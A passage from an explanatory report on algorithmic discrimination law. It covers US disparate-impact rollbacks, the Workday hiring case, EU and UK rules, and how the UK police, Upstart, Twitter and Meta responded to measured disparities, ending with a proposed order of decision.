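| Predict a better target | To measure the result | Low, especially if the new target also suits the business better |
| Drop a feature with little bearing on the decision | To measure the result | Low |
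| Choose the model with the smallest gap among equally accurate ones | To compare finished models | Fairly low |
| Penalise the gap, or reweight records by group, during training | To adjust the model, but not to score people | Disputed |
| Add race or sex as a feature | To score each person | High |
| Set a separate threshold for each group | To decide each case | Very high; Title VII forbids it for employment tests |

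Scholars disagree about how far *Ricci* reaches. Kroll, Huey and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), read it as a reason to build fairness in at the design stage, because correcting an algorithm already in use might count as disparate treatment. Pauline Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that an employer may still audit a model and change it for future applicants. New Haven had discarded particular people's exam results, whereas nobody is entitled to have an employer keep using a flawed model. Ho and Xiang warned in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that the Supreme Court's hostility to racial classification threatens many of the methods computer scientists have proposed. Cen and colleagues note a narrower view, that disparate treatment law should apply to algorithms that take protected characteristics as inputs.

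The US government has since taken a stricter position. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies, argued in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose is to alter the racial balance. Under this view, an employer that picks one of two equally accurate models because it rejects fewer Black applicants could be breaking the law. The office cited a 2026 ruling on electoral districts and a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case, neither of which concerned hiring.

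This position is hard to reconcile with the Office of Legal Counsel's statement, in the same opinion, that refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact can support an inference of intentional discrimination. An employer that knows about the fairer model could then risk liability whether it adopts the model for its racial effect or refuses it.

### Changes in federal policy

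In April 2024, nine federal departments and agencies were still promising to apply civil rights law to automated systems. Their *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) attributed possible discrimination to a system's design and use as well as its data. A year later, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

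The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau followed in April 2026 with a rule on equal credit. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule removed the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact, from 21 July 2026. The bureau argues that the credit statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex, and that this phrase does not refer to effects (KPMG, 2026). Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that by then the bureau had told Congress its examiners were looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

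The rule changes the regulation but not the statute, and Black and colleagues point out that courts have consistently found that the statute prohibits disparate impact. Opponents are asking courts to overturn the rule. According to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, one case was already pending in the District of Columbia when the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another on 29 October 2026. Mortgage lenders also remain liable under the Fair Housing Act, and a legal briefing on Mondaq advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis.

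The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had already stopped bringing disparate-impact employment cases when the Justice Department issued its June opinion, according to The Employer Handbook. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had asked for that opinion, which concluded that the agency's 1978 guidelines on selecting employees are unconstitutional. Those guidelines contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records.

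Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, however, and it remains there. The June opinion is advice to an agency and does not bind courts, so employees can still sue.

### The case for and against liability

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that almost every hiring requirement disadvantages some group, so employers who fear liability will balance their workforce by race. It also objects to the burden of proving that a test is justified. The 1978 guidelines list 34 "essential" pieces of documentation for one common kind of study, which checks whether a test predicts job performance. The Office would therefore use disparate impact only to detect likely intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and a complainant's alternative would have to be just as effective and no more costly.

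Few machine learning models would fail that test. A fairer model would not count as an alternative if it lost 1% of its accuracy, a loss some lenders would accept. The Office also presumes that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are related to the job, although the Supreme Court struck down these requirements in *Griggs*.

Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, defends the existing law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). She argues that it protects people of every race and sex and forbids only unjustified impacts, so it does not force employers to favour anyone. The law also gives employers a reason to check that hiring software measures something the job requires. In 2021 the EEOC used the law to win relief for women whom a trucking company had turned down because of a test. Many of them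 had done the work before, and the company had no evidence that the test related to the job.

*Ricci* partly supports each side. New Haven discarded exam results because of race, partly for fear of a disparate-impact suit, which is the behaviour the Office of Legal Counsel worries about. But the city lost, so employers could already be held liable for that response. One case cannot show how often employers react this way, and neither side gives figures.

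### The states' response

On 17 September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, responded with *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate-impact liability is constitutional and that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite laws passed by Congress. They also recommend that organisations collect data to make sure their practices are fair. The guidance creates no new duties, but the attorneys general warn organisations that state officials still intend to enforce these laws.

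A state may therefore require a national lender to do what the federal government discourages. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law bars (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies that build or use high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care. It mainly requires companies to tell people when a system affects an important decision, explain adverse results, and let people correct their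 data and ask for human review. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched private case is against Workday. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, which includes a separate recruitment product. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023 after employers that used its platform rejected him more than 100 times, sometimes within minutes of his applying. He argues that Workday is liable as the employers' agent. If courts accept that argument, applicants could sue a vendor directly.

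In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join an age discrimination claim against Workday as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let other claims proceed, including one that Workday's software uses signs of disability such as gaps in employment. She also held that California's discrimination law could cover applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from California (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday says that its software considers only job qualifications.

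The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel excluded age from its opinion because the Constitution treats age differently from race. The age claim, which has advanced furthest in the case, is therefore the least exposed to the federal government's argument.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse similar groups for race, sex and disability. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also argues that each employer switches the features on, configures them and makes its own decisions. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

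That last comparison is relevant to causation because it contrasts hiring with and without the software. But it relies on applicants' declarations instead of measured rejection rates, and the two sets of employers may differ in other ways. An age disparity would also be difficult to measure, since Workday says the data exchanged in the lawsuit do not include applicants' ages. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

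### The European Union

The EU term for disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Under the EU's 2000 directive on racial equality, a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A court deciding whether the rule is necessary will consider whether a less harmful one would do, so the claimant does not have to supply an alternative as a separate step.

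Favouring a disadvantaged group is legally risky in Europe too. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider each man's individual circumstances. A separate threshold for each group that a computer applies automatically looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*.

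The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and reduce them. High-risk systems include most software for hiring and for assessing people's credit. To detect and correct bias, companies may need data on race or health, which EU privacy law normally restricts. The Act permits them to use such data if it is strictly necessary for this purpose and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must limit access to the data, not share it with other organisations, and delete it once the bias has been corrected.

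These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The older discrimination laws apply in the meantime.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Equality Act 2010 also prohibits unjustified indirect discrimination. Its Public Sector Equality Duty further requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. This duty governs how a public body reaches a decision and does not require equal results, so a police force can comply with the duty and still use a system with a disparity, provided the system is otherwise lawful.

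The Court of Appeal applied the duty to facial recognition in *Bridges* (2020), a challenge to South Wales Police. The judges had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but they ruled against the force because it had never tried to find out, either directly or through independent tests, whether the software treated people differently by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential, but the judges held that this did not relieve the force of its duty. A UK public body can therefore break the law by failing to test for a disparity, even if nobody proves that one exists.

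### When a test becomes evidence

US law gives many private organisations a reason not to test their models for disparities. A test that finds a disparity can help a complainant with the first step of a disparate-impact case, which is to prove that the disparity exists. A record of fairer models that the company rejected can help with the last step, which is to show that a less discriminatory alternative was available. A company that doesn't test can still be liable, because the law on disparate impact does not depend on what the company knew. But a complainant without the company's data may never be able to prove the disparity.

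Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its system has an unlawful disparity, which would cost it $20 million if proved in court. If complainants would have a 5% chance of proving it without the company's own test results and a 50% chance with them, then testing without fixing the disparity raises the expected cost from $300,000 to $3 million. Testing therefore makes financial sense only if the company expects to fix what it finds, and the case for testing weakens as its lawyers become less sure that a fix is lawful.

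One response is to put lawyers in charge of bias testing. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data as confidential legal communications. Workday had stated that its lawyers selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice and not business use, and that it had not given the data to a regulator. It did not lose this protection by announcing publicly that it tests for bias. According to another law firm's account, cited by PYMNTS, Workday did have to produce the historical data underlying its audits, which would let the applicants run their own tests.

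Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run bias tests under the direction of their lawyers. This may persuade a cautious company to test at all, but it can also make the results less useful. Engineers need the results to improve a model, but using them that way could weaken the company's claim that the tests were only for legal advice. Customers and applicants learn that the company tests its software, but not what the tests found.

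Federal credit law gives lenders a narrower protection for "self-tests". It covers tests that create new information, such as sending people to pose as borrowers, and applies only if the lender corrects any likely violation. Calculating a model's approval rates from existing application files does not qualify.

Regular inspections used to give lenders a reason to address disparities, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's examiners now look for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. A lender may worry that a memo explaining that it chose a model because the model approved more Black applicants could count as such evidence.

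Federal officials and the states disagree even about measuring disparities. The 1978 guidelines require an employer to justify a test only if it has an adverse impact. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that employers often cannot know this until they measure the test's effects, and that doing so brings race into almost every hiring decision. The 14 state attorneys general see the same data as a way to obey the law.

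The EEOC voted in July 2026 to scrap the reports in which larger employers give the race and sex of their workforce, subject to public comment. *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026) urges readers to oppose the change. The magistrate judge in the Workday case had ordered the company two months earlier to hand over its own reports. Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers, so the reports could show whether it knew of possible disparities.

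## What do organisations do when a measured disparity conflicts with their stated values?

When an organisation measures a disparity that seems to contradict its stated values, it first has to work out what those values require. "We treat everyone equally" can mean at least three things:

- **The same rule:** the organisation applies the same criteria and threshold to everyone.
- **Equal error rates:** the system makes mistakes about each group equally often.
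- **Equal outcomes:** the system selects, approves or flags the same share of each group.

An employer that promises equality might apply one threshold to everyone and select 60% of one group and 45% of another. It has kept its promise if equality means applying the same rule, but not if it means equal outcomes. Comparing error rates could support either conclusion, because a system can select qualified people at the same rate in both groups and still select a larger share of the unqualified people in one of them.

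Few organisations say in advance what they mean by fairness, so managers can choose a definition after seeing the figures. Amsterdam, unusually, chose a fairness measure for Smart Check before testing the system. The UK police, Upstart, Twitter and Meta had made no such commitment when they faced disparities, and they responded in different ways.

### Face searches in the UK police database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Police can search it for faces similar to a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from CCTV. The software lists the people whose photographs score above a threshold. Police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The *Summary* also says the government wants to "remove bias in facial recognition algorithms entirely".

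The National Physical Laboratory tested facial recognition software for the Home Office, which received the first findings in March 2024, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026, *Police*). Police chiefs learned in September that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). The National Police Chiefs' Council responded by raising the threshold for suggesting a match.

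The share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change a month later. The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias. Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable responsible for the database, said police had reverted "to best protect the public from those who could cause harm", DESIblitz reported.

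The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives results at two thresholds. A false positive here is a search that returns a match for someone who is not in the database.

| Person in the search picture | False positive rate at 0.8 | False positive rate at 0.9 | Correct matches found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0% | 98% |
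| Black | 5.5% | 0% | 87% |

At a setting of 0.8, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for people over 41. Wilding and Boffey report that at some settings the rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women. That ratio is unreliable, because a rate of 0.04% represents at most one or two false matches among the laboratory's 3,914 searches. The 9.9% figure is more reliable because it represents roughly 58 false matches, although these involved only 60 volunteers.

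A false match harms someone in the database who looks similar, rather than the unknown person in the search picture. Because false matches are more common between people in the same demographic group, a search for a Black woman is most likely to put other Black women under suspicion.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces use. The Home Office says that, at that threshold, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory, the software found the right person in only 91.9% of searches at a threshold of 0.9, so forces probably use a lower one.

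At 25,000 searches a month, the fall from 56% to 14% would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match, but it does not show how many useful leads the police lost. The higher threshold mainly saved officers time if most of those matches were wrong, but it let offenders go unidentified if many were right. The laboratory's results cannot be used to determine which happened, because they came from clear photographs, and correct matches from blurred CCTV pictures may score much lower.

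### The official defence and the inspectors' findings

The Home Office argues that human checks protect people from the software's bias. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then reviews the match and looks for other evidence. After the tests, the police reissued their training and guidance on these checks. But the laboratory tested only the software, so its figures don't measure how much of the disparity the checks remove.

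Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned because of a false match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design", as quoted in Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. The ICO was not in a position to check either. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says the regulator had only just learned of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

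The government asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. Their November 2026 report found that some officers relied too heavily on matches, and it also found problems at earlier stages. Bot Mutiny reported that investigators did not always look for enough supporting evidence before acting. Some users searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people. Forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, exposing the people in them to false matches.

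CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. The figure under the stricter threshold was 14%, though the two figures may count searches differently. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said that police were not logging their use of the software, so people could become suspects without knowing why. Without such records, the absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that the checks work.

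The other part of the defence is replacement software made by Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found a range of thresholds at which the software made no errors for any group. Outside that range, error rates differed between groups. At a low threshold, the false positive rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41. At a high threshold, the software found 97.4% of the Asian people in the database and 92.5% of the Black people in it.

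Most of the test photographs were clear, so the safe range may be narrower for the photographs that police use. The police will also be free to move the threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia tests describes changes to the settings as a matter of "operational policy", so police chiefs could face the same choice again.

In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational tests in early 2026. On 4 November 2026, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, it said that forces could adopt the new software "from next year", so the replacement was still unavailable more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias. There may have been a quicker fix, as Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec, which made the existing program, had since released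 more accurate versions.

### Upstart and its monitor

Upstart, a US company whose models assess loan applicants for banks, describes its mission as providing credit "based on true risk". In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published results from the company's own tests. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at interest rates 16% lower on average, and widened access for every racial group tested. But a model can approve more people in every group and still leave a large gap between the groups' approval rates.

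For *Educational Redlining* (2020), the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, submitted loan enquiries that differed only in the applicant's university. A hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more on a five-year, $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University.

Later that year, Upstart, the campaign group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed that a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, would monitor the company's lending. The firm found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a substantially lower rate than white applicants, and then looked for a less discriminatory algorithm. In its final report, in March 2024, the firm said that it and Upstart could not agree on whether an alternative with a smaller disparity was accurate enough to use.

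Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how to judge a small loss of accuracy. The monitor argued that a loss within the normal uncertainty of the existing model's performance should not rule out an alternative, but Upstart did not accept this standard.

Suppose a model's forecast of the default rate is typically wrong by half a percentage point, and an alternative would raise actual defaults by a tenth of a point. A lender could not detect the increase from one quarter's results, though it could still be expensive across a large volume of loans. The uncertainty weakens the lender's case against the alternative, because it cannot be confident that the loss exists.

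The monitor could recommend a model but not impose one, so the decision was Upstart's, and the monitoring ended without agreement. Executives at other lenders can also decline an alternative model. Upstart's position is consistent with its mission if "true risk" means the most accurate prediction available, but it is harder to reconcile with a promise to remove avoidable disparities.

### Twitter's image cropping

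Twitter used to crop large photographs automatically to fit users' timelines. It used a model trained on records of where people look in pictures and centred each crop on the point with the highest predicted interest. In September 2020, users posted examples in which the crop showed a white face and hid a Black one. Twitter replied that its tests before launch had found no racial or gender bias, but agreed to look again.

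In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, the company's researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) paired photographs of people from different groups and recorded whom the cropping model favoured. Compared with an even split, the results favoured women over men by 8% and white people over Black people by 4%. The gap was larger between white and Black women (7%) than between white and Black men (2%).

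The researchers found that choosing a single point made the disparity worse. If one face scores 0.51 for interest and the other 0.50, the crop shows only the first, so a small but consistent difference in scores can decide many crops.

The researchers recommended that Twitter remove automatic cropping rather than retrain the model or pick at random between high-scoring points. They argued that measures of group fairness could not capture the harm of being cut out of a picture, and that users should decide how to present their own photographs. In May 2021 the company began showing photographs of standard proportions in full. Around the same time, it listed "equity and fairness of outcomes" among its principles for machine learning. The change met that principle and took little away from users, who did not need the crop.

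A contest Twitter held that August showed how much its study's findings had depended on the choice of groups. The winner altered computer-generated faces and found that the model favoured those that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Twitter's study had not tested for age or weight. The company laid off most of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter.

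### Meta's housing adverts

Facebook's advertising policies banned discrimination, but its delivery software could still show an advert mostly to one group. In June 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a housing discrimination case brought by the US Justice Department. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the legal maximum. It also agreed to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system to reduce disparities in who saw housing adverts.

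Meta introduced the Variance Reduction System in January 2023. It works while an advert is running:

1. Meta estimates the sex and racial makeup of the people who are eligible to see the advert. It estimates race from surnames and addresses, and adds random noise to protect privacy.
2. After enough people have seen the advert, the system compares their makeup with that of the eligible audience.
3. It adjusts how strongly the advert competes for later views, in order to bring the two closer together.
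4. It repeats the comparison until the campaign ends.

Meta had to limit the difference between the makeup of a housing advert's eligible audience and that of the people who saw it. If women are 50% of the eligible audience and 38% of those who saw the advert, the difference is 12 percentage points. By the end of 2023, the difference had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of the covered housing adverts when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race.

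Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's system for reducing differences in ad delivery with real adverts in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. The system reduced the differences but raised the price of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The researchers pointed out that the settlement counted views instead of people reached, and that Meta could comply by showing an advert to fewer people in the favoured group. For example, if an advert reaches 6,000 men and 4,000 women from equally large eligible audiences, cutting the number of men to 4,000 removes the gap without showing the advert to any more women. The researchers also tested another method that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the extra expense was avoidable.

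A court approved the targets and an outside company checked Meta's compliance, so Meta did not decide alone whether it had done enough. The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, Meta can now choose whether to keep the system.

### What each response costs

These organisations combined several responses, and the costs often fell on people who had no say in the decision.

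| Response | Example | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the cause | Police replace the face-matching software | Money and delay | Taxpayers, and people exposed to the old software in the meantime |
| Constrain the output | Meta adjusts who sees an advert | Higher prices and smaller audiences | Advertisers, and people who no longer see the advert |
| Add human review | Officers check each possible match | Staff time, and mistakes that reviewers miss | The organisation, and people who are wrongly matched |
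| Justify the disparity | Upstart defends its more accurate model | Fewer approvals | Applicants whom an alternative would have approved |
| Change the measure | A lender compares itself with the historical gap | A disparity that disappears from reports | People affected by the disparity |
| Withdraw the system | Twitter stops automatic cropping | Loss of whatever the system did well | Its users, and anyone treated worse by the process that replaces it |
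| Carry on | Police restore the lower threshold | Continuing harm | People whom the system wrongly flags |

Fixing the cause is the only response that can reduce a disparity without a continuing trade-off, but it takes the longest, so an organisation must decide what to do in the meantime. The police could have kept the higher threshold until the replacement was ready, but they chose to rely on human review.

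Human review appeals to managers because it does not require changing the system, but reviewers do not always catch the system's mistakes. By March 2026, at least nine people in the United States had been wrongfully arrested after face recognition errors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Police held one of them, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours when she was eight months pregnant, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

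A justification can be sound if the organisation has evidence that the practice serves its purpose and has looked for other ways to serve that purpose. Changing the measure can also be right, such as when the original labels were wrong. The change is least credible when a manager makes it after a bad result and stops publishing the old figure.

Withdrawal suits a system that people can easily do without. Twitter lost little by withdrawing its system, but Amsterdam returned to caseworkers whose mistakes also affected some groups more than others. Withdrawal is not always voluntary. US regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years after false matches led staff to confront customers, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods.

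Carrying on is easiest for the organisation at first, so it is the likely result when nobody is clearly responsible for deciding. The police did make a decision, but the people most affected did not hear about it for more than a year.

### A defensible order of decision

An organisation can defend its response more easily if it takes these steps in order:

1. **Check the measurement.** Staff state which meaning of equality the organisation has promised, choose a measure that fits it, and check the labels, the sample size and the groups compared. Twitter's first tests found no bias, and its second study still missed age and weight.
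2. **Trace the origin.** They change one decision at a time and see whether the disparity moves. In the police case, raising the threshold greatly reduced it.
3. **Cost the alternatives.** They estimate what each option would do for every group, including the option of doing nothing.
4. **Name who decides.** One person or committee has the authority to choose, and somebody outside the team that benefits from the system can challenge the choice.
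5. **Record the reason.** The record gives the figures, the options rejected and the people expected to bear the cost.
6. **Measure again.** Staff set a date for a new test on real cases, and agree in advance what result would change the decision.

The order matters because each step can change the next. An organisation that starts with remedies may spend money on more training data when the threshold caused the disparity. One that weighs the alternatives before checking the measurement may give up accuracy to close a gap that arose by chance. If the possible harm is serious, such as a wrongful arrest, the organisation can apply a temporary safeguard before it finishes the first step.

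The police were weakest at estimating what a higher threshold would lose and what it would prevent. Suppose that, of 1,000 searches, 560 return possible matches at the lower threshold and 200 of those include the right person. At the higher threshold, 140 return matches and 120 include the right person. Raising the threshold would lose 80 correct leads and avoid 340 lists that contain only innocent people. If only 130 of the 560 had included the right person, raising it would lose just 10 correct leads and avoid 410 wrong lists. The published documents report only how many searches return matches at each threshold, which is not enough to choose between them.

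With the full figures, police chiefs could also have considered compromises, such as using the lower threshold for murder investigations and the higher one for shoplifting, or requiring a second independent check for any match that scored between the two thresholds.

They also made the decision largely among themselves. The government now plans an independent watchdog and a legal requirement to test police technology for bias. The Home Office says that in extreme cases the watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using a system. The watchdog could also check the fourth and fifth steps, if the police are required to give it their test results.

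### When equal measures harm the group they should help

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) argues that an organisation should not equalise a measure if that means ignoring the consequences. It shows mathematically that the common definitions of fairness usually lead to policies that serve everyone's aims less well than some available alternative. In a model of university admissions, for example, enforcing these definitions produced a class that was less diverse and less well prepared than one the university could otherwise have chosen.

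One of their examples is screening for diabetes. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people, some with a 4% risk of undiagnosed diabetes and the rest with a 1% risk. Doctors think a test is worthwhile only for people at the higher risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 4% risk, all tested | 200 | 600 |
| Cases the tests find | 8 | 24 |
| Healthy people tested | 192 of 984 | 576 of 972 |
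| False positive rate | 19.5% | 59.3% |

Here a false positive is a healthy person whom the doctors select for a test. The doctors apply the same rule to everyone and estimate everyone's risk correctly, but group B's false positive rate is three times as high because more people in group B are at high risk.

The doctors could equalise the rates by testing only about 198 of the 600 high-risk people in group B. But they would then find about 8 cases in that group instead of 24, leaving 16 people with diabetes undiagnosed.

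The example is a strong objection to treating equal error rates as a goal in every case, but it depends on accurate risk estimates and a shared view of how harmful a mistake is. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs also applied one threshold to everyone, yet it passed over sicker Black patients. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that poor labels can make a risk score misleading. Organisations often discover that their labels are poor only because someone investigated a measured disparity.

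In a related reply, *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that unequal error rates suggest unfairness without proving it, and so give an organisation a reason to look further. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell share the concern about closing gaps by making some people worse off. They propose setting a minimum standard for every group and raising any group that falls below it. In the diabetes example, a better risk estimate could spare healthy people in group B a needless test without missing any cases.

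The order of decision can accommodate both sides if staff treat the disparity as a reason to investigate and compare the consequences before they act. In the diabetes example, the first two steps would show that the gap comes from a real difference in risk, and the third would show that closing it would mean 16 fewer diagnoses. The doctors could then record why they left the gap in place.

The police could make a similar argument for the lower threshold, since people from ethnic minorities are also victims of crimes that a correct match might solve. But a diabetes test mainly benefits the person who takes it, whereas a police search puts one person at risk of a false match for the benefit of others. The police would therefore need to show, for each group, how many correct matches they gain for each innocent person they list. When staff measure again, they should report those numbers as well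 as the gap, because a gap can close while every group does worse.
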